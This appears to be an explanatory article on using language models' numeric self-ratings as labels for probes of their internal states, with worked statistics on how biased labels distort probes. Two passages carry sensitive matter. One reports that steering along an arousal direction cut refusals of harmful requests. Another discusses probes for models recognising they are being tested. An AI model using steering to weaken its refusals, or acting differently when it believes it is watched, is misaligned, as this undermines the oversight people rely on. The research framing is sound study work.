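# Using language models' numeric self-ratings as labels for their internal states

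## Self-ratings, probes and how one comes to label the other

A self-rating is a number that a language model gives when asked to rate its own state on a scale, such as its confidence from 0 to 100 or its interest from 0 to 9. Researchers and AI companies collect self-ratings to learn about a model's internal states, meaning variables that the model's activations carry while it processes text. The term implies nothing about whether the model experiences anything. Some researchers also use self-ratings as labels, which are the values they use to train or test a tool that reads the state directly from the activations. Whether a self-rating is good enough to use as a label depends on what it measures and what else raises or lowers it.

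Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, record a typical case. A simulated user tells LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, about a move to a new city and asks how to decide what to get rid of. The model recommends sorting everything into three piles. The next message, on a different subject, reads "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" and requests only the number as output. The model answers 5. A researcher can store that 5 with the activations from the same moment, repeat this over thousands of replies, and look for a pattern in the activations that separates the high numbers from the low ones.

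### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA 3.1 8B represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through 32 layers. Each layer computes a result from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

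Studies of self-ratings mostly take activations from the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. The choice of token matters because activations can depend only on the text up to that point. The rating question therefore can't affect activations from the reply about the three piles, which comes before it, but it can affect those from the start of the answer "5".

A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. If $h$ is the activation vector, the probe's output is

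$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per entry of $h$ and $b$ is a constant. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the output grows as $h$ moves along it. Ridge regression finds $w$ and $b$ from examples, each an activation vector $h_i$ with a numeric label $y_i$, by minimising

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, a probe with four thousand weights and only a few hundred ratings to fit could reproduce every rating exactly, including the noise, and then fail on new cases. Researchers usually try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that predicts best on held-out examples. The procedure fits whatever numbers the researcher supplies as labels, regardless of what they mean.

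The other common way to build a probe needs only two groups of texts, without numeric labels. The researcher averages the activations within each group, and the difference between the two averages is the probe's direction. Martorell and Bianchi built their happiness probe this way. They had each model answer the same neutral questions (such as what photosynthesis is) once when instructed to be happy and once when instructed to be sad. They also divided each coordinate by its variance, because in some models a few coordinates with very high variance would otherwise have dominated the rest.

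*World Properties without World Models* (2026) re-examines several such decoding results with the methods of the original studies, using ridge regression for place and time and difference of means for pain and emotion. The methods probably differ because of the labels available. Cities have coordinates and events have dates, but nobody has a table of true values for pain, and self-ratings seem like a way to supply those values.

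Two figures describe how well a probe predicts the labels. The correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions and labels follow a straight-line relationship, whatever their units. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Adding two points to every prediction of a well-fitted probe lowers $R^2$ but doesn't change $r$.

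Good prediction does not show that the model uses the direction for anything, because the probe may have latched on to something that merely accompanies the state. Steering tests this. The researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model is running and looks for a change in the output. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, who move confidence ratings up and down in this way, write the operation as

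$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \hat{v},$$

with $\hat{v}$ the direction, rescaled to the typical size of an activation vector, and $\alpha$ the strength and sign of the push. Careful studies repeat the test with random directions of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model somehow.

### Three ways to read a rating

Just before a model writes its answer, it has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a researcher can derive a rating from those probabilities in more than one way. The statement "the model answered 5" leaves out which way the researcher chose.

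One option is to take the most probable digit, which is simple and gives the same result on every run. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does this in an experiment where the digits 1 to 9 stand for nine sentences, one of which the researchers have injected into the model's activations. Averaging the digits would be meaningless there because they only identify sentences. On a rating scale, however, the digits are quantities, and taking only the most probable one discards information about how probable the others were.

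Another option is to sample the model's answer as in an ordinary chat, by drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. This sampled digit is what a user sees, and it can change from one run to the next even when the model and conversation are the same.

The expected digit uses the whole distribution. It is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each:

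$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \, p(i), \qquad p(i) = \frac{P(i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} P(j)} .$$

Here $P(i)$ is the model's probability of beginning its answer with digit $i$. Dividing by the sum discards whatever probability went to tokens that are not digits. Take an invented model that gives 0.08 to the digit 4, 0.48 to 5, 0.08 to 6 and 0.16 to 7, with the remaining 0.20 on words such as "I" or "As". The digits hold 0.80 between them, so after division their shares are 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.20, and

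$$r = 4(0.10) + 5(0.60) + 6(0.10) + 7(0.20) = 5.4 .$$

The most probable digit is 5. Among runs that produce a digit, sampling would give 5 about 60% of the time and 7 about 20% of the time. Suppose that after the next reply the share of 5 falls to 45% and the share of 7 rises to 35%. The most probable digit is still 5, but the expected digit has moved to 5.7.

In the conversation about the move, the model wrote 5 and its expected digit was 5.29. Martorell and Bianchi compared the readings on 32,000 answers from eight models. For happiness, the expected digit correlated at 0.44 with their probe's value at the start of the answer, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for a sampled one. The expected digit also had the highest correlation for interest and focus, though the correlations for focus were much lower. For impulsiveness, the readings hardly differed, and no correlation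 exceeded 0.10. Dividing by the sum of the digits' probabilities made little difference, because the digits already held 99.9 percent of the probability on average.

The expected digit also has limits. A model split evenly between 2 and 8 has an expected digit of 5, a number it would never write. On a scale up to 100, the answer may run over several tokens, which complicates the sum. The calculation also needs access to the model's probabilities, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) notes that most deployed models do not expose them. Someone using a chat interface can approximate the expected digit by asking many times and averaging the answers, though this takes more compute. Both methods average out the randomness of sampling, but neither corrects a tendency to rate high.

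### Training label, check, substitute

Once researchers have the number, they put it to quite different uses, and an error in it does different damage in each.

When a rating is used as a training label, it is the $y_i$ in the ridge formula. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models rate 27 emotion words for pleasantness and arousal, then fitted ridge regression to the ratings to find matching directions in the models' activations. A probe trained this way predicts the model's ratings, and calling it a probe for the state itself requires separate evidence.

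Other researchers build the probe without any ratings and use ratings afterwards as a check. Anthropic did this in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Researchers interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, asked it to rate its overall sentiment from 1 to 7, and correlated the ratings with 57 separately constructed emotion probes. The strongest correlations were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". The signs are as expected, but the correlations are moderate, and selecting the largest of 57 inflates them. A low correlation would also have been hard to interpret, since either the probe or the rating could have been at fault.

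The evidence for a probe is stronger when self-ratings are only one of several checks. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used synthetic reinforcement-learning data to find a direction in Qwen3-8B that should track how likely the model's current strategy is to succeed. The direction separated high from low stated confidence, correct from corrupted code, and text with backtracking from text without it. If the confidence ratings turned out to be worthless, the case for the direction would be weaker, but the other two results would still support it.

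The rating can also replace a probe, in which case no activations are used. The same system card reports Mythos 5's average self-rated sentiment as a finding about the model's welfare. Across interviews on 41 opening questions, with around 40 interviews for each, the average was 4.51 on the 7-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The two most recent comparison models averaged 4.38 and 4.43, and older ones 3.5 to 3.6. Anthropic used the measure again for Mythos 5.1. It trusts comparisons between models more than absolute values, which seems right, though a comparison is reliable only if the models use the scale in the same way. Without a second measure to check the rating against, any error in the rating carries over into the conclusion.

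### Why researchers ask

The practice is hard to drop because most of the states in question have no criterion, meaning an independent measure of what the label should stand for. Confidence is the main exception, because a researcher can check whether the answer was right. Researchers have no similar way to check whether LLaMA 3.1 8B was a 5 for happiness after it recommended three piles.

Researchers can sometimes train a probe on a model's behaviour instead of its self-ratings. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a model's choices to train a probe for how much it favours a task. They showed the model two tasks at a time, let it pick one to complete, and calculated a score for each task from many such picks. A ridge probe fitted to these scores for Gemma-3-27B predicted the scores of unseen tasks with a correlation of about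 0.87. They also pushed the activations of one task along the probe's direction and those of the other task against it. Reversing the sign of the push changed the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports that steering along such a direction moved the model's stated ratings of tasks from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", so choices and ratings seem to draw on something in common.

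That is a stronger label than a self-rating because it is based on what the model does. It also takes much more work: the earlier write-up describes roughly fifteen comparisons per task over 10,000 tasks, while a rating takes one extra message and one token of output. And it works only for states that show up in the model's choices. It is not obvious, for example, which pair of options would reveal how focused a model is, though the model can easily be asked to rate its focus.

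This practice has some support from human psychology, where people's reports are the usual evidence for their pains and desires. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) cited a survey in which consciousness scientists put more confidence in such reports than in behavioural or neural measures. They proposed extending the method to AI systems, as a source of evidence about whether a system has states that would make it matter morally. But they considered the self-reports of 2023 models spurious, since a model may say it is in pain because it was trained on human text full of such statements, or deny it because human evaluators rewarded denials.

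They proposed training models on questions with known answers about themselves, such as whether a model could perform a given task or had produced a given passage, in the hope that the skill would carry over to questions about pain or desire. They suggested comparing the result with a control model trained on similar questions that require no self-knowledge. A difference between the two models' answers would indicate what introspection had contributed. They also wanted to test whether reports stayed consistent across contexts and between variants of a model. They warned that the training might itself alter the states under study, and they were not confident that any of these methods would work.

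The plan called for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to corroborate the reports by testing whether internal states plausibly related to the reported ones helped cause the reports. This test needs an internal measurement that is independent of the reports. A probe trained on self-ratings does not qualify, because the researcher fitted it to agree with them.

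## What a self-rating may be a rating of

A rating question is usually about the model's own state, but other things in the conversation can also affect the answer, including some that have little to do with the model.

Suppose a user tells a model that her dog died last night and asks for help with a message to the vet. After the model writes the message, a researcher asks it to rate how happy it is from 0 to 9, and it answers 3. That rating could reflect at least six things.

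### Six things the number may follow

A self-rating may reflect the meaning of a single word. A model that has learned from a great deal of text can rate "died" as unpleasant whatever the story around it. To test for this, a researcher can keep the word and change the news, so that the vet thought the dog had died, but she is fine. If the rating stays the same, it probably reflects the word, and if it rises, it reflects at least the mood of the text.

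The mood of a text can differ from the mood of the person who sends it, as when a novelist cheerfully asks for help with a gloomy funeral scene. A self-rating that drops in response to the scene follows the text's mood, while one that stays high may follow the user's. A researcher can run the same test on a story with one delighted character and one miserable one by changing only which of them is speaking.

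A researcher can separate the user's mood from the model's state by keeping the user's message fixed and varying the model's reply. Martorell and Bianchi did this to check their probes. They had models answer again with an added instruction, such as to be as happy as possible, then removed the instruction before reading the activations. A researcher could also ask for a rating after these replies. A rating that depends only on the user would be the same after a cheerful reply as after a gloomy one. A model's replies can express a different emotion from the user's. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), two small models rarely expressed surprise when replying to a surprised user, and a one-line instruction greatly changed which emotions their replies expressed.

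If the rating tracks the model's state, it could track the state during the reply or the state after the question asking for the rating. Reading a probe at both points shows which one it tracks.

The last possibility is that the rating reflects a learned description. Training may have taught the model to say that it is content, or that an assistant would be a little sad to hear about a dog, and it can produce the matching number whatever its activations represent about happiness. Steering along a happiness direction tests this, since a rating based on a fixed description should not change. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of research on pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, points out that a belief about one's own state is separate from the state. A model could have consistent beliefs about its moods that are all false because it has no moods.

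Psychologists have a similar problem with people. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* distinguishes semantic valence, which is knowledge of whether something is good or bad ("This is a happy family photo"), from affective valence, which is the response itself (feeling happy at the sight of the photo). The two can occur together in one judgement and are hard to separate. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes an experiment in which Givon and colleagues tried to separate them through instructions. They told one group to report what they felt, and another to answer "pleasant" if they knew that most people would find the thing pleasant. A researcher could give a model the same two instructions. If the answers never differed, the self-ratings would not be evidence of anything beyond general knowledge.

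### Twenty-seven emotion words

The labels that Sun and colleagues used are clearly ratings of word meaning, although their paper calls them self-reported. They were looking for two directions in a model's activations, one for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) and one for arousal (how calm or activated). They started from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human raters had labelled as neutral or with one or more of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of each comment that had only that label, then subtracted the average for neutral comments. This gave one vector per emotion at each layer.

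The researchers then asked the model for the valence and arousal of each emotion, on scales from −1 to +1, and averaged its answers over three prompts. One prompt begins "Rate the emotion label", another is about "affective properties of emotion words", and the third requests a best guess at the label's coordinates. None mentions the model's own state. LLaMA 3.1 8B rated joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. It gave grief a valence of −0.67, the same as embarrassment and disappointment, although most people would call grief the worst of the three.

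Each vector has thousands of entries, so Sun and colleagues first used principal component analysis to find the directions (components) along which the 27 vectors differ most. This gave each emotion a short list of scores, one per component. They then used ridge regression to find the weights that best turn these scores into the ratings. Adding up the components in proportion to their weights gives one direction in the model's activations for valence and another for arousal. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the emotions' positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.97 and 0.81 for Qwen3-14B.

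Sun and colleagues computed these correlations on the same 27 emotions they used to fit the weights. They report no held-out emotions or cross-validation, and they don't state the number of components or the strength of the penalty on large weights. With so few emotions, fitting and testing on the same data can inflate the correlations considerably. Without a penalty, a regression on $k$ components explains on average $k/26$ of the variation in 27 random numbers, so ten components would reach a correlation of about 0.62 with pure noise, and twenty about 0.88. The penalty lowers these figures by an unknown amount, so the 0.87 for arousal is hard to interpret. The valence result is more convincing because the first component alone reached 0.89, where noise would typically give about 0.2.

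Sun and colleagues also ran a harder test, using words from outside the 27. They took 44,728 English words with human ratings from the NRC-VAD lexicon, ran each through LLaMA and measured its position along the two directions. The correlation with the human ratings peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so position accounted for about half of the variation in valence ratings and about a twentieth in arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak arousal result to the use of isolated words, since arousal depends on a situation that a single word can't supply. Overfitting may have contributed too. But the arousal direction isn't just noise, because pushing LLaMA's activations upwards along it at moderate strength cut refusals of harmful requests from 86.5 to 59.5 percent, while random directions changed refusals by at most 2 or 3 points.

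In the most telling test, Sun and colleagues replaced the model's 27 pairs of ratings with the human ones and fitted the directions again. The fit for valence stayed at 0.97. For arousal it rose from 0.87 to 0.95 in LLaMA, from 0.79 to 0.83 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.81 to 0.87 in Qwen3-14B. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.90 for valence and above 0.65 for arousal at every layer of all three models. A cosine of 0.65 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, so the two arousal directions were related but could differ considerably.

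Human ratings fitted LLaMA's activations as well as the model's own ratings did, or better. One would expect them to fit worse if the model's ratings held information about the model that people lack. Overfitting should have helped both sets of labels about equally. LLaMA's valence ratings also correlated at 0.95 with those of Qwen3-8B, a model from a different company. The simplest explanation is that the labels reflected knowledge about words that both models had learned from human writing, and that the arousal ratings were a noisier version of the ratings people would have given.

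Sun and colleagues also caution that the ratings are of 27 words, while the vectors come from passages of text, and that the regression by construction finds directions that match the word ratings. They treat the match between ratings and vectors as a sign of coherence, because the way a model rates "anger" agrees with how it processes angry comments. These labels are good enough for making generated text more or less pleasant, or for getting rough norms for words that nobody has rated. They are no use for finding out what state LLaMA was in after the message about the dog, because the prompts contained no question about LLaMA's own state.

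### Emotion probes that follow any speaker

Asking a model about its own state removes one source of confusion, but the emotion directions in its activations may not represent that state in particular.

The main evidence comes from a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which Williams reviews in detail. They collected short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and recorded the model's activations as it processed each story. The vector for an emotion is the average activation for its stories minus the average for the others. The method used no self-ratings, yet the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The vectors also respond to more than single words. When the researchers varied only the dose in "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", the activations shifted along the same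 axis as the dose became dangerous.

A search for emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant, the character that a chat model plays by default, found none. The model has one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party. It uses the same two sets whether the speaker is the Assistant, the user or a character in a story. The activity that precedes a fearful reply from the Assistant also appears when the model predicts a fearful message from the user.

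This complicates any comparison between a probe and a rating. After the message about the dog, a sadness probe and a happiness rating of 3 could agree because both reflect the user's sadness. Reading the directions for the current speaker while the Assistant is writing should reduce this problem, but it would not distinguish the Assistant from a character whose lines the Assistant is writing.

Sofroniew and colleagues find it useful to say that the model, in its role as the Assistant, has "functional emotions". Williams thinks the vectors may be closer to beliefs about how various individuals, including the Assistant, feel. But Williams concedes that the overlap doesn't settle which view is right. People probably use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's, and whatever marks a state as the model's own could be elsewhere in the network.

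Similar geometry appears in models not trained as assistants. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has only learned to predict text. The main axis correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. The correlation was already 0.48 in the embeddings, the fixed vectors the model assigns to tokens before processing any context. So a good part of the valence structure is knowledge about words, though not all of it. In documents that contained the name of an emotion, that emotion's vector peaked on the name only 6.1 percent of the time.

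An arousal probe from this method also depends partly on which model wrote the training stories. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two small open models, Gemma and Apertus, each on stories by both. Peak correlations for valence ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across all combinations. For arousal, the peaks were above 0.40 in both models with Gemma's stories and at most 0.21 with Apertus's. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how easily a classifier could use the activations to distinguish pairs of emotions, and built a map from the results. In Gemma-2-9B, the map matched human word norms significantly in 36 of 42 layers, again without any self-ratings. A self-rating could match this kind of geometry solely because of the model's word knowledge.

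### Preference, difficulty and awareness of being tested

Studies of other states raise the same question, although most of them take their labels from something other than self-ratings.

Ren and colleagues come closest to having a model rate its own state. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), they put conversation transcripts in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part, and asked "How happy did the above experience make you feel overall", from 1 to 7. They also asked which of two conversations had made the model happier or less sad. Williams reports that the two measures correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models. Ren and colleagues trained their probe on the comparisons, and it predicted them with 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 84.6 percent for a statistical model fitted directly to them.

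A model that knew which conversations people enjoy could consistently answer questions about its own happiness without consulting any internal state. Williams also notes that a question that presupposes happiness may lead the model to play a character who has it. It would be safer to treat the numbers as ratings of the conversations until someone shows the model the same transcripts, presents them as another assistant's work, asks how happy that assistant was, and gets different answers.

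Gilg and colleagues ran a stronger check on their preference probe, whose labels were choices. As a control, they trained a second probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which encodes what a task is about. They then compared harmful tasks with benign ones on the same topics, once with Gemma-3-27B as its default Assistant and once under a prompt to play an evil character. The preference probe scored benign tasks higher by 4.52 under the Assistant and harmful tasks higher by 1.15 under the evil character. The control probe scored benign tasks higher both times. The preference probe therefore seems to follow the current character's preferences, not just the task's content. But the control probe did reverse its scores for true and false statements under a prompt to lie, so each new state needs its own comparison.

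A model's rating of a problem's difficulty may reflect how hard the problem is for people or how hard it is for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes for both, trained on activations from before the model begins its answer. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for difficulty estimated from language models' attempts, but the two figures come from different sets of problems, and the labels based on models' attempts are noisier. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) uses difficulty annotations from a mathematics dataset as labels, so its probe also measures the difficulty of the problem rather than how hard it is for the model.

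The results of these three studies suggest how a self-rating could go wrong, although none of the studies used self-ratings. A model asked how hard it finds a problem may instead report how hard people find it, because that information is more readily available to it than its own chance of success. Problems that people find hard but the model usually solves, or the reverse, would show which of the two the rating follows.

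Researchers have labelled models' awareness of being tested according to either the prompt or what the model writes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses the type of prompt, such as whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use, and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to a range of open models. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem had a judge model mark passages of a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. A model can process a test prompt without recognising it as a test, and can recognise one without writing that it has.

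A model's rating of its own test awareness may be a judgement about the prompt. That judgement is close to the state of interest, because recognising a test mostly means classifying the prompt as one. But a model could judge that a prompt looks like a test without registering that it is being tested now. A researcher could measure this difference by showing the model the same prompt twice, once as its own task and once as a record of someone else's, and comparing the ratings.

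## How errors in the labels pass into the probe

A happiness rating can follow the user's mood and still carry some information about the model's own state. The size of the errors partly determines whether a probe trained on such ratings measures that state, but it matters even more whether the activations encode the cause of the errors.

A simple model of the rating separates the possible causes:

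$$r = a s + b c + e .$$

Here $s$ is the state being rated, such as happiness. The biasing factor $c$ is something else that affects the rating and is also encoded in the activations, such as the user's mood. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how strongly the rating depends on each. The random error $e$ is unrelated to anything in the activations, such as the chance of sampling a 5 when a 6 was almost as probable. To keep the formulas short, every variable has an average of zero, so the probe needs no constant term.

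### What least squares does with each part

Least squares chooses the weights $w$ that make the average squared gap between $r$ and $w \cdot h$ as small as possible. At that point the gap has zero covariance with every entry of $h$, because otherwise a small change to that entry's weight would improve the fit. This condition gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h)\, w = \mathrm{Cov}(h, r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(h, r) .$$

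$\mathrm{Cov}(h, r)$ shows how much each entry of the activations varies with the rating, and $\mathrm{Cov}(h)$ shows how the entries vary with one another. Multiplying $\mathrm{Cov}(h, r)$ by the inverse of $\mathrm{Cov}(h)$ keeps the probe from counting the same information twice when several entries carry it.

Covariances add, so the rating's three parts contribute separately:

$$w = a\, w_s + b\, w_c + \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(h, e) = a\, w_s + b\, w_c .$$

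The vector $w_s$ is the probe that perfect labels for the state would produce, and $w_c$ is the one that perfect labels for the user's mood would produce. The term for $e$ vanishes because random error doesn't vary with the activations. Random error lowers $R^2$ because no probe can predict it, but it doesn't change the probe's direction. The bias from the user's mood turns that direction towards $w_c$.

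Statisticians know this result from regressions on a proxy for the quantity of interest. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) regress the label's error (label minus truth) on both the predictors and the truth. If the coefficients are $\alpha$ on the predictors and $\gamma$ on the truth, a regression that would give $\beta$ with true labels gives $(1+\gamma)\beta + \alpha$ with the proxy. For the rating, $\gamma$ is $a - 1$, which only rescales the probe, and $\alpha$ is $b\,w_c$, which changes its direction.

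### A noisy rating and a biased one

Suppose $s$ and $c$ are independent, each with variance 1, and the activations encode them along perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$. Then $w_s = u$ and $w_c = v$.

A noisy rating could be $r = 0.6 s + 0.8 e$, where the state $s$ and the noise $e$ each have a variance of 1. The rating's variance is then $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The probe is $w = 0.6 u$ and its output is $0.6 s$. This output accounts for only 0.36 of the variance in the ratings ($R^2 = 0.36$), but its correlation with the state is 1.0 because it is the state multiplied by a constant.

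If the rating is biased, with $r = 0.6 s + 0.8 c$, the probe is $w = 0.6 u + 0.8 v$ and its output equals the rating exactly, so $R^2$ is 1.0. But the output's correlation with the state is 0.6, and the probe's direction is 53 degrees away from the state's.

Both ratings correlate with the state at 0.6, but fitting a probe removes the error from the noisy rating and none of it from the biased one. The probe trained on the biased rating is therefore the worse measure of the state, even though it predicts its labels better. Confidence ratings may be biased in this way, because Miao and Ungar found separate directions for a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

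The difference disappears when ratings are used only to check a probe. An independently built probe that measured the state perfectly would correlate at 0.6 with either rating. A probe that measured $0.6 s + 0.8 c$ would correlate at 1.0 with the biased rating, so a researcher who used that rating to choose between the two probes would choose the less accurate one.

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran an experiment close to these two cases. They trained linear probes on activations from a model in the GPT-4 family as it processed science questions, using sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. One set came from a weaker probe that used only part of each activation vector. A new probe with the whole vector could reproduce the weaker probe's mistakes, and it was not much more accurate than its labels. Another set consisted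 of correct answers with some flipped at random, and the probe trained on these was far more accurate than its labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the weaker probe's answers, the new probe came close to the weaker probe's original accuracy, because it averaged out the flips but still learned the weaker probe's mistakes.

Which errors count as random also depends on the probe. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a learner restricted to a fixed set of directions drops the part of a label's error that lies outside them and keeps the rest. In their example, the labels have an average squared error of 5 in two settings, and the learner trained on them has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The learner can do worse than its labels because it also fails to represent part of the truth.

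Researchers often keep the layer whose probe best predicts held-out labels, and biased labels can make this rule select a worse layer. Suppose one layer encodes only $s$ and a later one encodes both $s$ and $c$. When trained on the biased rating, the earlier layer's probe measures the state perfectly but has an $R^2$ of only 0.36. The rule therefore selects the later layer, whose probe has an $R^2$ of 1.0 but correlates with the state at 0.6.

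Ridge regression can make the problem worse. For any fixed penalty, the probe is still a sum of one part for $s$ and one for $c$, but the penalty shrinks a part more when the activations vary less along its direction. If the user's mood moves the activations four times as far as the state does, a penalty that halves the state's contribution reduces the mood's by only 6 percent. The probe's correlation with the state then falls from 0.6 to 0.37. A topic or a user's mood could easily affect the activations more than the state does, since both are present throughout the text.

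### Why more data does not reveal the bias

Held-out accuracy compares the probe's output with ratings it was not trained on. Those ratings come from the same model and contain the same $b c$, so a probe that has learned the user's mood scores higher. The test can detect a probe that has memorised noise, but not one that has learned this bias.

A larger sample helps only with random error. In a small sample, $e$ correlates by chance with some entries of the activations, which tilts the direction slightly. If a probe with 100 weights is trained on uncorrelated activations of equal variance, its output correlates with the state at about 0.91 with 1,000 of the noisy ratings above, and at about 0.99 with 10,000. With the biased ratings, the correlation is 0.60 at both sample sizes.

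Averaging repeated answers has a similar limit. Suppose a rating is $r = 0.6 s + 0.48 c + 0.64 e$, where $s$ is the state, $c$ is error from the user's mood, and $e$ is error that varies between answers. If the model answers once per conversation, the probe has an $R^2$ of 0.59 and correlates with the state at 0.78. Averaging 16 answers divides the variance of $e$ by 16 and raises $R^2$ to 0.96, but the correlation with the state remains 0.78 because the user's mood was the same for all 16 answers. Using the expected digit as the label has the same limit.

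A researcher cannot solve this problem by analysing only the activations and ratings. Define a new state $t = 0.6 s + 0.8 c$. An error-free rating of $t$ would produce the same data as the biased rating of $s$, so the researcher cannot tell from the data which of the two they have. Li and Cai construct a case with two sources of imperfect labels and two possible truths. A learner trained on one of the sources does worse than its labels under one truth and better under the other, but everything a researcher can observe without true labels is the same in both. They also show that a researcher can use a limited number of correct labels to determine which sources to trust, and that the number needed depends on how the sources differ, not on the size of the activation vector. For most states of a language model, however, nobody has even a few correct labels.

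A test set in which $c$ no longer correlates with the label can expose a bias. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe had learned to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. A probe trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently made that mistake on 7.2 percent.

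Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, report a similar failure in Qwen3-14B. Their probes distinguished three types of reasoning with 100 percent cross-validated accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length. Each type came from a single benchmark, so removing the effects of source may well have removed the differences between types too. Perfect accuracy on held-out questions was still no evidence that the model represents the three types differently, though the drop to chance doesn't prove that it represents them alike. The labels in both studies came from researchers. Self-ratings are harder to test this way, because the researcher has to guess what $c$ might be before varying it.

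The worked cases assumed that $s$ and $c$ are independent, but in real conversations they often won't be. If the user's mood correlates with the model's state at 0.5, the probe from the biased rating correlates with the state at 0.82 instead of 0.6. That figure holds only while mood and state stay correlated, and the probe will mislead in conversations where they differ. Correlation can also make a probe appear to detect a concept that the activations don't represent. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a synthetic test of a representation that did not contain the concept. Probe accuracy was about 50 percent when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task and rose as the correlation did, even though the labels were correct.

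### Ceilings

If a model rates its interest as 9 out of 9 in nearly every conversation, its ratings have little variation for a probe to fit. Suppose the state follows a normal distribution, the activations encode it perfectly, and the rating follows the state without error until the rating reaches the top of the scale. If half of the conversations reach the top, the best linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.73. If 90 percent do, the $R^2$ falls to 0.27, and the ratings have less than 4 percent of the variance they would have on an unlimited scale.

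If the activations are normally distributed too, the ceiling shrinks the probe's weights without changing its direction, and with enough data the output still correlates perfectly with the state. A low $R^2$ on ratings crowded at one end is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the state. But the probe needs more data, because most examples have identical labels. With 1,000 ratings, 90 percent of them at the top of the scale, and a probe with 100 weights, the output's correlation with the state would be about 0.88.

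The outcome is worse if the few lower ratings have something else in common. Suppose the model rates its interest below 9 only when a user writes about a death. A probe can then predict the ratings by detecting mentions of death, and its direction may have little to do with how interest varies in other conversations. The high ratings can't correct this, because they are the same for mild and strong interest.

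### Bias that differs between groups of prompts

Some biases affect only some kinds of prompt. For example, a model's happiness might have the same distribution in coding tasks as in personal conversations, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while its ratings are exact except that they are 2 points lower when it is coding. Activations usually make it easy to tell code from conversation, so the probe learns the 2-point gap along with the state and predicts the ratings with an $R^2$ of 1.0. Its output correlates perfectly with the state within either group, but the correlation falls to 0.71 over an equal mixture of both. A researcher who compares the groups will wrongly conclude that coding makes the model less happy.

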